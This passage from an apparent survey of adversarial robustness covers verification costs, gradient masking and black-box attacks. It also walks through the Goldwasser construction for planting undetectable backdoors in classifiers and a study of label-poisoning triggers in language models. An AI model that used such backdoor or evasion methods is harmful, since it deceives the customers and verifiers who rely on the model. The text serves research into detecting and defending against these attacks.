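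Running times on real networks vary widely. Katz and colleagues checked an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLU units. Each unit can be active or inactive, which in principle allows 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. They tested whether a perturbation of up to 0.018 could change the network's confidence in any label by a given amount. Around one input, their program took five seconds to find a confidence change of 0.01 and about two hours to find one of 0.02. It took 10.6 hours to prove that a change of 0.03 was impossible. At the other four inputs, every proof took between 7 and 25 minutes.

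Marro and Lombardi also compared ordinary attacks with exact searches on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The shortest distance found by any of seven attacks was, on average, only 2.04% to 4.65% longer than the true minimum. If the nearest adversarial example was 5 grey levels away, the attacks would typically find one at about 5.1 or 5.2. An NP-complete problem can therefore be easy to solve approximately in practice. The comparison covers only networks small enough for an exact search, so we cannot infer from it how close attacks come on large ones.

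### Errors hidden behind a secret key

Cryptography relies on problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key, a much stronger property than worst-case hardness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses such problems to build a network in which every input has a close adversarial example that nobody can feasibly find without the key.

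Their construction uses digital signatures. A secret signing key produces a signature for any message, and a public verification key lets anyone check it. Nobody who has only the public key can feasibly forge a signature. A dishonest company that trains a classifier h for a customer could proceed as follows:

1. It generates a signing key and a verification key.
2. It divides the bits of every input into three parts: a long message w, a single bit t and a space σ for a signature.
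3. It adds a circuit to the network that checks whether σ is a valid signature of w and t.
4. If the signature is valid, the new network outputs the label that t specifies. Otherwise it outputs whatever h would.

To change the label of any input, the company sets t to the label it wants, signs w and t, and writes the signature into σ. Only t and σ change, so if a signature has n bits, at most n + 1 bits of the input differ.

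Those bits can be the least significant ones in an 8-bit image. A 512-bit signature would then change at most 513 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, by one grey level each. The Chebyshev distance is 1/255, the L2 distance at most 0.09 and the L1 distance at most 2.0, all well within the usual bounds.

Suppose h was perfectly robust. The two networks give the same answer except on inputs with a valid signature, so any adversarial example for the new network must have one. An attacker who found such an example without the signing key would have forged a signature. The weights do not help, because they contain only the verification key, and neither do other altered images, because their signatures do not make it feasible to sign a new image.

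The conclusion assumes that secure signatures exist, which requires one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers generally assume that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. The original classifier must also be robust, and no current image classifier comes close to perfect robustness. With an ordinary network, an attacker could ignore the hidden mechanism and look for errors that were already there. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore state the general guarantee as only that seeing altered inputs does not make new adversarial examples easier to find.

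The attacker also needs precise control over the input. In this version, changing one bit of the message invalidates the signature, so slight noise or image compression would disable the mechanism. Goldwasser and colleagues propose defending with a form of randomized smoothing, but warn that a trainer who expects this defence could use error-correcting codes to make the mechanism withstand some noise.

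Anyone who inspects the network may be able to spot the signature circuit. In a second construction, the trainer runs a standard algorithm on the customer's data but tampers with its random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient program can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights. However, the same perturbation works on every input, so anyone who subtracts an original from its altered version learns the key. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether one construction can avoid both weaknesses.

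The second construction also limits what verifiers can certify. A sound verifier cannot certify the dishonest network at the distance of its hidden adversarial examples. If an efficient verifier often certified the honest network at that distance, it could be used to tell the two networks apart. So no efficient verifier can often certify networks trained with this algorithm at that distance, even if some of them are robust.

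*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a trainer cannot hide a key in this way by altering only the labels of training examples. The network would have to learn to recognise the secret trigger from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn it too. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a simple keyed trigger worked for the attacker, but the defender could recover it. A cryptographically hard trigger failed for both. The proof assumes that the defender can obtain representative examples of the trigger, which may be difficult. The restriction does not apply to the method of Goldwasser and colleagues, in which the trainer controls the weights or the random numbers.

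These constructions show that a close adversarial example is not always easy to find, but they give no reason to think that the errors of ordinarily trained models are as hard to find.

### When one gradient step is enough

For randomly initialised networks, finding an adversarial example is provably easy. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, consider a network whose output f(x) is positive for one class and negative for the other. For an input of length √d, they show that with high probability:

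- the output f(x) is at most a moderate constant, whatever the value of d
- the gradient also has roughly constant length
- the gradient barely changes until the input has moved by a distance comparable to √d.

The network is therefore almost linear over a region much wider than the distance to the boundary, and one step of constant length in the right direction along the gradient changes the sign of the output. The proof for ReLU networks requires somewhat more hidden units than inputs, but not exponentially many.

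The step has an L2 length of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, which is the root-mean-square pixel value. If that value is 0.5, the step's length is close to the usual L2 bound for CIFAR-10. A step that follows only the sign of the gradient would need a Chebyshev bound of roughly 3 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet. These are order-of-magnitude estimates because the theorem does not specify its constants.

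*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* extends the one-step result to any fixed number of layers, and *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2023) removes the limit on width. Montanari and Wu distinguish this result from the geometric arguments in the previous section, which explain why adversarial examples are common but not why such a simple method finds them. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient.

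Researchers don't yet know whether trained networks are easy to attack for the same reason. Some networks resist a single-step attack because their designers trained them against it, but multi-step attacks still fool them.

Tests show that some trained networks are easy to attack when the attacker has the weights. Three of the CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy of 0% at a Chebyshev bound of 8/255. AutoAttack used an average of only 183 to 195 forward and backward passes per image on these three, compared with almost 6,700 on the two most robust networks. Of the three, C14 had been trained against Chebyshev attacks, and C15 and C16 against L0 attacks.

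Across the networks, the average number of passes rises almost linearly with robust accuracy, by about 96 for each percentage point. AutoAttack stops working on an image once it succeeds, so nearly all the extra passes go to images on which every attack fails. The 35-fold difference therefore does not mean that each successful attack on the stronger networks took 35 times as much work. To measure how hard the successful attacks were, a study would have to report their passes separately.

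### Attackers without the weights

An attacker who can see only the network's scores must run the network many more times to estimate the gradient than an attacker with the weights needs to compute it. The most direct method is to change each input value slightly in turn, query the network again and see how the scores change. Estimating a complete gradient this way takes 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,529 for an ImageNet photograph, whereas an attacker with the weights needs one forward and one backward pass. A 100-step attack on CIFAR-10 therefore takes 307,300 queries instead of 200 passes, even though the bound and the adversarial examples within it are the same. If the system returns only a label, the attacker usually learns nothing from this method, because a slight change to one value rarely changes the label.

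Black-box attacks can need fewer queries than simple gradient estimation does. Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, searches without estimating gradients. An attacker can also run a white-box attack on a similar network and send the result to the target network. This is called a transfer attack, and it may need only a single query. Its success rate depends on how similar the two networks are, so it can vary at the same ε.

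Reusable perturbations would reduce an attacker's work further, because even if the first perturbation took a lot of work to find, each later image would take almost none. In the two-ball model of Sutton and colleagues, with as many dimensions as an ImageNet photograph, a perturbation that pushes one point 0.02 past the boundary also makes the classifier mislabel about 99.9% of the other points in that class. Bubeck and colleagues note that one direction also works for different inputs in their random ReLU networks.

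### Why a failed attack proves little

A network can look hard to attack because the attack used on it is unsuitable. Gradient masking occurs when the gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. This can happen when the network's output saturates and rounding makes the gradient zero. The adversarial examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient no longer finds them.

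The 2024 defence "Ensemble everything everywhere", for example, makes several copies of an image at different resolutions and adds random noise to them. It then uses a rule called CrossMax to combine predictions from several layers of the network. After rescaling the scores, CrossMax takes each class's third-highest score across the layers, so that one or two fooled layers can't decide the answer.

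The defence seemed convincing. It did well against AutoAttack, and an unlimited attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced recognisable cat features. Earlier robust networks had shown the same property. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked it again at the same Chebyshev bound of 8/255, using 100 test images from each dataset:

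| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single improvement on CIFAR-10 came from a transfer attack. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that version, and then tested the resulting images on the real defence. This worked better than attacking the defence directly, so CrossMax had been obscuring the gradient. An attacker without the defence's weights could not copy the method exactly, because the substitute used them.

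The defence did make attacks require more computation. The strongest version of the attack used up to 400 steps and averaged up to 100 gradients at each, so it could need 40,000 gradients per image. That could matter to an attacker with little computing power or only query access. But it does not support the original robustness claim, which was about whether adversarial examples existed within the bound.

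Two existing tests would have revealed the problem earlier. The first plots the loss around an image, and here the plot was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when the random choices were fixed. The second replaces the network's final layer with one trained so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. A good attack should then succeed every time, but the original evaluation's attack succeeded on only 60% of images. This test is particularly useful because it measures the strength of the attack separately from the robustness of the network.

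Scionis and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own attacks, which all use gradients and may therefore overrate networks that mask them.

Attacks can contain mistakes too. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation ran several attacks in a row and measured the bound at each stage from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so some perturbations were ten times larger than allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the error. For the corrected evaluation, the researchers saved the attacked images and checked them with a separate program. This check takes little computation because it only measures the distance from the original image and runs the classifier, several times if the classifier is random.

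### What to report beside ε

A study that calls a network easy to attack should state the metric and the bound, and also:

- how many images the attack succeeded on, preferably at several bounds
- whether the attacker had the weights, the scores, only the labels or a similar network
- how many passes or queries each success took, and how many the failures used up
- whether the attacker needed a new search for each image or could reuse one perturbation
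- whether the changed image still works after being saved, compressed or photographed
- how often random perturbations of the same size cause an error.

Part of this information is available for C16. With the weights and a Chebyshev bound of 8/255, AutoAttack left none of 1,000 test images correctly classified, using an average of 192 passes per image. C16 is therefore easy to attack for someone who has its weights. An attacker without the weights might need many more queries, and one who had to work through a camera might fail.
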